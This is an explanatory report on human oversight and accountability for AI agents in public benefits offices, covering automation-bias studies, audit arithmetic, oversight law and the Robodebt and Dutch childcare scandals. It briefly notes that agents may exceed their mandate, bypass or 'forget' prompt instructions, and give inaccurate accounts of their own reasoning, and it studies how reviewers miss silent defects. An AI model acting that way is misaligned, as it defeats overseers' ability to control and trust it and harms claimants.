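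Green thinks all three rely on abilities that people mostly lack. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the matter less carefully. It can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

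The usual remedies have often failed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Letting officials overrule the system did not reliably help either, because they often overruled it in the wrong cases. American judges frequently detained defendants whom the system had advised releasing. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from Allegheny County, where staff who screened child welfare reports overrode many of their tool's errors.

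People also ignore good advice, so automation bias is only part of the problem. In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested which advice people follow. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of automation bias.

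They did find what they call selective adherence. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and again it made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. Dutch civil servants in a later experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many parents of childcare benefit fraud, which may have made officials more careful about discrimination.

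*‘Just like I thought’*, another experiment from before AI agents, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. An officer like this will resist a recommendation that conflicts with what she already believes, whether it is good or bad. A caseworker who thinks that people with irregular wages tend to cheat would have found the cleaner's suspension convincing.

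### Professionals who knew the AI was biased

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this on a larger scale. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In 2023, each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how the applicants had performed in earlier tasks, such as adding up numbers or repaying a loan.

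One group of 460 people decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned more by following either AI, but they often ignored its advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

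The biased AI still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased AI they favoured men. The biased AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. Advice that people mostly ignore can have this effect because a small influence in the same direction adds up over many decisions. An organisation that looked only at how often its staff disagreed with the software would find frequent disagreement here and might conclude that the oversight was working.

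Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their figures support a weaker claim, that participants' preferences for men or women and for Germans or Italians influenced their choices about as much with the fair AI as without AI.

In interviews afterwards, thirteen of the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to be told when to override the AI and whether their decisions had turned out well. A caseworker usually gets no such feedback, so the cleaner's case looks like a success if she never complains.

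In a summary of the research, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from a more recent hiring experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three candidates to interview from a group of five, four of whom were equally qualified. When simulated AI recommendations favoured one race, participants tended to favour it too.

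The Washington participants seem to have followed the AI more closely than the European professionals did, possibly because their best candidates were equally good and following the recommendation appeared to have no downside. Many decisions in a benefits office are similar, because the caseworker has no strong reason to disagree with the software about a borderline file.

### People who supervise AI agents

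Supervising an AI agent is harder than judging a recommendation, because the reviewer may have to follow a long series of actions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Each participant worked under three conditions, in which the agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the final checks fail, or had a "silent defect" that the checks did not detect. The researchers recorded participants' clicks, gaze and heart activity.

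Participants readily noticed that something was wrong when a check failed, but they often missed defects that made no check fail, and were still highly confident. Many of them ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, or misread evidence of it. This agrees with older research on automation bias, and adds that reviewers can be busy and feel alert and still miss the defect.

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users of AI. One said they checked a system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some knew they were not checking and thought the task was not worth checking, which is often a sensible judgment about how to use one's time.

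The cleaner's suspension was a silent defect. The agent had sent a letter, the deadline had passed and the file was complete. The envelope returned from her old address could have served as a failed check, but it was in a box in the post room. On this evidence, showing returned mail on the caseworker's screen would probably help more than telling the caseworker to be careful. However, a study of thirty-six people writing code is a small basis for advice to a ministry, and programmers, unlike the caseworker, can run a program to see what it does.

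*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its final output. Developers cannot test everything in advance either, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions that a flexible agent might take. The article concludes that people need to supervise agents as the agents work. That is a reasonable response to silent defects, but it brings back the labour that the agent was supposed to save, and people stop paying attention when they watch a system that is nearly always right.

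*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) focuses on how people find and define errors in the work of agents that operate a computer. A person who stays involved can supply her own knowledge and preferences as the task changes, but she can correct only the mistakes she finds.

Very little of this research has taken place in real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how software developers oversee their agents, finds that most earlier work either used artificial checking tasks or was largely conceptual. Despite this limited evidence, keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in American government, according to Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

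### What a checking rule buys

The benefit of checking an AI agent's decisions depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Reviewing each decision for three minutes takes 500 hours. If the reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they correct 80 and leave 120.

In general, the number of errors left is

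total errors × (1 − share of errors that reach a reviewer × catch rate).

The table varies both shares. In the last two rows, the office reviews the riskiest-looking tenth of decisions, which contains half of the errors.

| Checking rule | Catch rate | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, three minutes each | 20% | 500 | 40 | 160 |
| Everything, three minutes each | 40% | 500 | 80 | 120 |
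| Everything, three minutes each | 80% | 500 | 160 | 40 |
| A random tenth, three minutes each | 40% | 50 | 8 | 192 |
| A random tenth, three minutes each | 80% | 50 | 16 | 184 |
| The riskiest tenth, three minutes each | 40% | 50 | 40 | 160 |
| The riskiest tenth, ten minutes each | 80% | 167 | 80 | 120 |

Spending ten minutes on each of the riskiest decisions corrects as many errors as spending three minutes on every decision, and takes a third of the time. This assumes that the office can tell which decisions are risky and that the extra minutes double the share of errors caught. Either assumption could be wrong. The cleaner's file did not look risky, and the programmers who missed silent defects were often making the wrong checks, so more time would not necessarily have helped.

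The benefits office reviews only suspensions. If 400 of the 10,000 decisions are suspensions and 20 of those are wrong, reviewing them at three minutes each takes 20 hours. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors, 8 people keep their payments and 12 still lose them. The other 180 errors are payments that should have stopped, and no caseworker sees them. Reviewing only suspensions may still be reasonable, because wrongly stopping a payment is usually worse than wrongly continuing one.

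The example so far assumes that reviewers introduce no new errors. Suppose instead that they review every decision, catch 40% of the 200 errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions. They correct 80 errors and create 98 new ones, so the office ends the month with 218 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have had without review. At this catch rate, review reduces the total only if reviewers wrongly reverse fewer than about 0.8% of the correct decisions. Green's evidence that officials often override algorithms in the wrong cases makes it a serious possibility that review would increase the number of errors.

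Checking a random sample of decisions corrects few errors, but the office can use it to estimate how often the agent goes wrong if the reviewers are good at finding mistakes. If they check 1,000 decisions and catch 8 of the 20 errors, the office will estimate an error rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 2%. With 10,000 decisions a month, it would report 80 errors to parliament and count the other 120 as correct decisions that a person had the chance to check.

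## Oversight and accountability that an organisation can build in

An organisation can oversee an AI agent by having people check its decisions one at a time, but an office could follow its checking rule perfectly and still report only 80 errors to parliament when its agent made 200. An organisation can also limit what the agent is able to do, decide in advance when to stop it, and let outsiders examine the results. The OECD's working group of government officials thinks the capabilities of agentic AI are developing faster than such arrangements.

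### Four designs for oversight

| Design | In the benefits office | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every decision | A caseworker confirms each suspension before payments stop | She can recognise a wrong suspension and has the time and authority to refuse it |
| People supervise the system and step in | The manager watches the number of suspensions and returned letters, and pauses the agent if either jumps | Trouble shows up in the figures she watches, early enough to prevent harm |
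| The organisation justifies the system before using it, and again later | The ministry publishes tests of the agent and of its caseworkers' checks, and elected representatives decide whether to allow it | The tests resemble real use, and the representatives are willing to refuse |
| An outside forum audits the system and can halt it | An auditor examines random cases and can order suspensions to stop | The auditor gets the records, understands them and does not depend on the office |

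The most familiar design is to have a person approve every decision, but human reviewers have a poor record with many routine cases. An article in FedScoop points out that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. The design suits a few weighty decisions, such as removing a child from home. It could also work for 400 suspensions a month if the office paid for the review time, which would be about 67 hours at ten minutes each.

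The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, approve only significant steps while remaining free to take over, approve only critical steps, or just observe and leave any audit until afterwards. IMDA warns that agents act so fast that people may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. If a fault wrongly suspends ten extra people a day and the manager checks the figures every Friday, fifty people may have lost their money by then. The office could make each suspension take effect a week after the agent decides on it, so that the manager has time to stop the wrongful ones.

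Green proposes the third design, which he calls institutional oversight, because he thinks rules requiring human oversight have failed. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification democratically before the agency could adopt the algorithm. In the benefits office, the director would have had to find out whether caseworkers with thirty seconds per name can spot a wrongful suspension. He could have tested this by slipping files with known errors into their lists. The caseworkers would probably have missed many, and the office would have known this before the cleaner lost her money.

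Green asks for monitoring after adoption rather than a second approval. That may be enough for a risk score whose formula stays the same, but an AI agent's supplier can replace the underlying model overnight. The office should therefore have to justify the agent again whenever its model, purpose or powers change significantly. Democratic approval is also limited because most voters do not claim benefits and might approve a system that saves money but treats claimants badly. Claimants therefore still need legal rights of their own.

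An outside forum can test whether the office's justification was true. Cranefield and Oren describe two old forms of such scrutiny. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. Estate auditors checked a steward's accounts against clear standards. A benefits agent needs both kinds, because an auditor can establish how many suspensions were wrong, but parliament has to judge whether that number is acceptable. One drawback Cranefield and Oren cite is that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious about change. That may be welcome when the decision is whether to stop someone's money, but it could also keep a bad deadline in place for years.

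*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that people should lead these audits. It objects to the habit of adding an automated controller for each automated system, because every added layer leaves less room for human judgement. But nobody can read 10,000 files a month, so auditors will need software to search them. The demand for human-led audits is reasonable if it means that people choose what to look for and decide what the findings mean.

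### What officials in six German agencies described

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They asked how these agencies oversaw digital projects and used the answers to judge how well existing oversight would work for AI agents.

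The agencies relied mainly on specialist units, rather than the public, to approve systems before use. Well-established oversight generally existed only where the law required it. Agencies had separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, with considerable authority, including vetoes, but only one official mentioned an AI body with formal powers. Project teams consulted the units when a particular event required it, such as a new project or a new kind of data. The officials did not generally think of oversight as continuing after approval.

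Relations between project teams and compliance units were often adversarial. Approval could take several rounds of changes, and some officials reported "self-censorship", or cutting back a project before the units saw it. This might be good if teams cut the risky parts, but a team that sees the data protection officer as an opponent is less likely to call her when an agent starts behaving oddly.

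Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents would make three existing problems worse. Agents produce too many events for a separate unit to approve one by one, so oversight has to be continuous. The staff who know the subject also need to understand the technology. Departments have to coordinate because an agent may use databases belonging to several of them. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend central coordination, with much of the daily oversight in the departments that use the agents. Officials who had worked in such mixed teams reported more successful projects.

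The interviews also give a reason to be wary of this recommendation, because staff outside the digital units already had heavy workloads and tended to see supervising imperfect software as one more burden. In the benefits office, daily oversight would fall to caseworkers who have ten minutes for twenty names, in a department that may have a savings target. Schmitz and colleagues accept that some central oversight must probably remain.

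The six officials interviewed are a small sample, and all came from a course on AI in the public sector that one of the researchers coordinated. The interviews are good evidence of how an agency can approve a system and then lose track of it, but they cannot show how common this is, especially outside Germany.

### The parts of an accountable delegation

Whichever designs it combines, the office must decide what it is delegating and who will answer for it. An accountable delegation has nine parts, each of which prevents a particular failure. Any of them can remain formally in place long after it has stopped preventing that failure.

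A written mandate prevents the agent from pursuing an aim that nobody chose. Almeida and colleagues want organisations to specify and record an agent's objectives, so that people can trace responsibility back to whoever set them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each deployment, a document that connects the organisation's policy on delegation to the system's design and daily oversight. A mandate as broad as "improve the accuracy of payments" is only a formality, because it would cover almost any suspension. A good mandate names some things that the agent could technically do but must not.

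Limited permissions address a different failure, in which the agent exceeds a clear mandate. IMDA advises organisations to enforce requirements for human approval through the system itself where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. An article in CDO Magazine recommends a gate of fixed rules between the agent and the official database. The gate rejects any change the agent proposes that breaks the law, the office's policy or the budget. The benefits office could program such a gate to refuse any suspension where a letter has come back undelivered. But the gate only stops changes that break a rule someone has written. Permissions also tend to grow, because wider access is often the quickest way to clear a backlog and people forget to withdraw it.

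The agent also needs a named owner, because when several people could have prevented a harm, each can blame the others. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of an agent that buys a plane ticket by mistake, which the user, the company that deployed the agent and the airline could each have prevented. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* recommends one clear internal owner for the agent's behaviour. The owner must be able to suspend the agent, and writing this power into her job description may not be enough. If the caseworkers who used to do the checks have left, suspending the agent would leave 10,000 claims unchecked, and few managers would dare to do that. The office therefore needs a plan for working without the agent, and should rehearse it.

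Giving each agent an identity means giving it its own account and credentials, so that staff can tell which agent did what. Without one, a suspension might be recorded under the caseworker's login, and she could be blamed for something she never saw. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", where an organisation keeps creating agents and loses track of them. An identity is of little use if several copies of an agent share it, or if the supplier replaces the model and the register still describes the old one.

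Records must let someone who was not involved reconstruct a decision. For the cleaner's suspension, that person would need the payroll entry as the agent received it, the letter and the address it went to, the version of the agent and its rules, and what the caseworker saw and for how long. Even millions of log entries may not include this information. An office can also mistake the agent's own account of its reasoning for a record of what caused the decision, when that account may be wrong. Schmitz and colleagues add that many processes in public bodies are still partly manual, so designers should not assume that software can observe everything. In the cleaner's case, no log would record the returned envelope in the post room.

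Notice and reasons prevent the person affected from losing her money without knowing why or what to do about it. The reasons must be specific enough for her to spot a mistake. The cleaner could see the mistake at once if told "Your employer paid you an extra sum on 3 May, and we treated it as a rise in your monthly wage", but not if told only "Your circumstances have changed". The notice should also go out by a second route, such as a text message, in case the letter goes to the wrong address.

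An appeal can keep an error from becoming permanent. The person who hears it must be able to change the outcome and must see the original documents, because someone who reads only the agent's summary will tend to repeat its mistake. Timing matters as much. If the office takes eight weeks to hear the appeal and the cleaner's rent is due in two weeks, the decision will come too late to save her home unless payments continue in the meantime.

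Incident reporting addresses harm that only one part of an organisation knows about, such as the breach of the Medicare portal that OpenAI did not disclose for weeks. The office should decide in advance what counts as an incident and set a deadline for reporting incidents to the owner and the regulator. Otherwise it may treat every wrongful suspension as a normal error and report only break-ins.

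The ninth part is a contract with the supplier, because most of the other parts depend on the supplier's cooperation. The contract should give the office, its auditors and the courts access to the records, even if the supplier considers them trade secrets. It should require notice before updates, allow the office to test them first, and make the supplier report faults it discovers in its work for other customers. It can also settle whether the office or the supplier pays for particular errors, within the general rules on liability. These terms achieve little if nobody in the office can read the records, or if changing supplier would take so long that the office could never threaten to leave.

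### Rules that apply across sectors

European law requires some of these parts. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least allow the person to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, so the cleaner's protection would depend on the safeguards in that law.

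Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a caseworker considers each case properly and can change the result. European data protection authorities have advised that token human review is not enough, and the EU's Court of Justice read the article broadly in a case about credit scores.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in British law with more permissive rules. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as the health information in many benefit claims. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on a name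 on a list probably does not meet that standard, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

Both laws give extra protection to the person affected only where no human is properly involved. An office therefore has a reason to keep a reviewer in place and describe her work as meaningful, whether or not she catches any errors. A record of how long she spends on each case, and how well she does on test files with known errors, would make that description much easier to check.

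The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Providers, meaning those who develop such systems, must design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Deployers, meaning the organisations that use them, have duties of their own:

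- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. This resembles Green's justification, except that the body assesses itself and the public does not vote. The Act also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a weak safeguard because the bias often persists after training.

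These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A benefits office that buys an agent today can therefore run it for more than a year before the AI Act requires anyone to oversee it, though the GDPR applies throughout.

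Singapore has chosen guidance instead. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, calls IMDA's framework the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses to deploying agentic AI responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework, which IMDA revised in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, advises on limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

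The framework includes an example from Dayos, an automation company that gave its own IT requests to an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user, with an audit of a selection every two weeks |
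| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

Dayos's method applies to a benefits office better than its percentages do. Restoring a payment is like resetting a password, because the office can correct a mistake later. Suspending a payment belongs at least in the middle row.

IMDA also suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves each case in four seconds is almost certainly not reading it. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a falling rate could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped paying attention. A high rate does not prove that reviewers have resisted the agent's bias.

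The *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), from the American research organisation the Urban Institute, sets out four principles for state and local agencies: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. It is for people who build AI agents that non-experts will use, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. A US government site for agencies that run cash assistance recommends the playbook for thinking through where human review remains essential.

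Cressman accepts that early projects and small teams may not meet every goal. Such teams should focus on the goals that matter most for their agent's risks, document what they cannot do and why, and plan to close the gaps later. This is realistic, and the record gives auditors something to ask about. But teams could also use it as a permanent excuse, so each gap needs a deadline and a limit on what the agent may do until then.

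### The benefits office's delegation file

Suppose the benefits office starts again and puts the whole delegation in one file. The numbers below are invented, and another office might reasonably choose different ones.

| Part | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Find payments that exceed what a claimant is entitled to. Do not treat a single payment as a change in monthly income. Expires after twelve months. |
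| Permissions | Read payroll and address records, write to claimants, restore payments and propose suspensions. Only a caseworker can suspend, after ten minutes with the original documents. The database refuses a suspension if a letter has come back or the office has tried only one way of reaching the claimant. |
| Owner | The director. He can stop all new suspensions the same day, and two trained teams can take over the most urgent checks. |
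| Identity | One account for this agent, which no person or other agent may use. The register shows the current model and rules. |
| Records | Data received, letters, delivery results, versions, proposals, and each caseworker's decision and time spent. Every month, someone from another department reconstructs five cases. |
| Notice | A letter and a text message that name the payment in question, say how the office interpreted it, and give a telephone number that a person answers. |
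| Appeal | An officer outside the team decides within ten working days. Payments continue until then. |
| Incidents | Any wrongful suspension that lasts more than a week, or three with the same cause. The owner hears within a day and the regulator within three. |
| Supplier | Thirty days' notice of updates, a test on 500 old cases before each one, full access for auditors, and reports of faults found elsewhere. |
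| When to stop | More than 5% of a week's letters come back, or more than one in ten appeals succeed in a month. |
| Known gap | The post room still records returned letters by hand. Until scanning starts in March, a clerk enters them daily. |

The file would have given the cleaner several safeguards. Under the mandate, the agent must not treat her back pay as a rise. If it does so anyway, the returned letter blocks the suspension. If the clerk forgets to record that the letter was returned, the text message may still reach her. These safeguards are not fully independent, because an out-of-date record could contain both an old address and an old telephone number.

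The file also costs money. The caseworkers' reviews take about 67 hours a month, and some people whose payments continue during an appeal will have to repay them. An office buying the agent to cut staff may lose much of the saving to these costs, and should calculate them before it signs the contract.

### What a clean audit can establish

The file is only the office's own description of what it does, so an outside auditor needs to check the decisions themselves. Suppose she picks 300 of the agent's 10,000 decisions at random at the end of the month, examines each thoroughly and finds no errors.

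If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that 300 random decisions contain no error is about

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.99%. If the true error rate were higher, an audit like hers would find at least one error more than 95% of the time, so she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. But 1% of 10,000 decisions is 100, so up to about 100 people may have received a wrong decision in a month when the audit found no errors. If 50 decisions were wrong, she would still have a 22% chance of finding none of them.

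The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she examines. If she notices only 40% of them, a clean audit is compatible with an error rate of about 2.5%, or roughly 250 wrong decisions. She should therefore also see the office's returned mail and successful appeals, because the agent's own file on the cleaner looked complete.

An error rate averaged over all decisions can hide errors in the ones that matter most. Only 4% of the agent's decisions were suspensions, so a random sample of 300 will contain about twelve. If all twelve are correct, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of suspensions were wrong, so more than eighty people could still have been wrongly suspended. She would do better to sample suspensions separately. If she checks 150 of the month's 400 and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that at most six of the 400 were wrong.

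Finding errors helps the auditor more than finding none, provided somebody has to act on them. The ministry could agree beforehand that if there are more than two wrongful suspensions among the 150, all new suspensions will stop until the office has found the cause. Without this rule, the director can promise improvements and let the agent keep proposing suspensions while the auditor waits for next year's report.

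## Public administration

A benefits claimant cannot switch to a better-run benefits office, because there is only one, whereas a customer who dislikes her bank's software can try another bank. A ministry also needs legal authority for what it does to people, while a company may generally do anything the law does not forbid. If a statute tells officials to calculate a benefit from what a claimant earned each fortnight, the ministry breaks the law by using a cheaper method, even one that is right on average.

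A caseworker answers to a director, who answers to a minister, who answers to parliament. Parliament also passes the laws that the ministry applies, so it sometimes has to investigate the effects of its own harsh rules.

### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Officials have discretion when the law leaves them room to choose. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers had changed who has it. They distinguished three kinds of agency:

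- In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and judge each case.
- In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials type a citizen's details into a program that leads them through fixed questions.
- In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or help people use it.

Dutch traffic fines were one of their examples. A camera records a speeding car's number plate, a computer finds the owner, and a fine arrives by post without any official considering the case.

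Bovens and Zouridis thought automation had brought the application of the law close to perfection. A clerk who disliked a student could no longer hold up his grant. But designers have to turn legal words such as "income" into code, and Bovens and Zouridis asked who would control that discretion and how people with difficult cases would get a fair hearing. In the benefits office, the analyst chose to treat a mismatch in one month's pay as a change in income. That choice affected all 10,000 claims, not just the claims on one caseworker's list.

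AI agents restore some discretion in individual cases. Suppose a cleaner is asked about a mismatch in their records and writes, "That was what they owed me from last year." Under a fixed rule, the sentence would make no difference, but an AI agent has to decide whether it explains the mismatch. A caseworker used to make that judgement, and now no official makes it, either in advance or when the case is decided.

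The office writes the agent's mandate, the supplier writes more detailed instructions, and the company that trained the underlying model has shaped how it interprets ambiguous sentences, probably without considering housing benefit. Someone who wants to know who exercised the discretion in the cleaner's case may therefore have to question all three.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed benefit overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019 and did not use AI. It relied on income averaging. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year, then compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

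Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She earns nothing in the other half, when she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$425 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

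An expert witness explained in The Conversation that Robodebt's method assumed stable earnings throughout the year. This was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The agency had previously asked employers for payslips when records disagreed. Under Robodebt, it expected claimants to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

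The agency raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the agency recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Several people had known or suspected this for years.

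| When | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services | Advised that averaging did not fit the law, which required fortnightly calculation |
| Early 2015 | Cabinet | Approved the scheme on papers that said it needed no new legislation |
| From 2017 | Tribunal members | Ruled in individual appeals that averaging alone could not prove a debt |
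| August 2018 | An outside law firm | Gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, which the department never had finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | Advised that the debts had no proper legal basis |

The tribunal was independent and repeatedly found the fault, but it was not an effective check because the agency generally accepted its losses in individual cases instead of appealing to the level where rulings were normally published. The agency repaid or recalculated that person's debt and kept averaging everybody else's income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme also survived several inquiries by oversight bodies. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on it in 2017 without settling whether it was lawful.

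The scheme ended after a claimant, Deanna Amato, sued. The government conceded her case in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared her debt unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, much of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Holding individuals accountable took longer. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all, but it could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate six people Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025.

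Robodebt supports the individualist view better than the ferry disaster does. Two departments and the cabinet each held only part of the knowledge, partly because particular people who had the legal advice did not pass it on. Blaming "the system" would understate those people's responsibility.

Better software alone would not have prevented the false debts. If the department had told an AI agent to treat averaged income as proof, the agent could have written more polite letters and still pursued the same debts. A good agent might have objected that the figures did not support the department's conclusion, but the department ignored human tribunal members who made the same objection.

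AI agents could make it harder to challenge a faulty system in court. Everyone subject to Robodebt faced the same rule, so one woman's lawsuit could end the scheme for all of them. If an AI agent misreads one claimant's letter and another's payslip, the ministry can call each a separate mistake. To show a pattern, the claimants' lawyers would need the agent's records for many other claimants.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

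According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefit. The parents had often made only minor paperwork errors, such as sending a document late.

A legal rule and a statistical model both contributed to the harm. The state paid parents an allowance in advance, and parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The tax authority interpreted the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share could have to repay all of it.

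From 2013 the model gave applications a risk score based on patterns in past cases, and staff checked those with high scores. Until 2018 the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to Amnesty International, staff could not see why an application had scored highly, which left them in much the same position as the caseworker with the cleaner's name on her list.

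The model made some parents more likely to face scrutiny, and the all-or-nothing rule made small mistakes financially ruinous once an official found them. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but the rule would still have bankrupted people over missing receipts. BTW Media, a trade publication, similarly argues that the scandal had no single technical cause.

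In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August and also recommended compensation. Most parents got no help from the courts, because the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

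Parliament held two inquiries. The first, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), established what had happened. The second examined several decades of government anti-fraud policy to find out how it could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), concludes that bad choices in making and applying laws laid the basis for much of the misery, and that officials treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (NL Times, 2024) explains that the state's focus in social security had shifted from helping people to preventing fraud, while cuts and digitisation left less help for those who struggled with forms.

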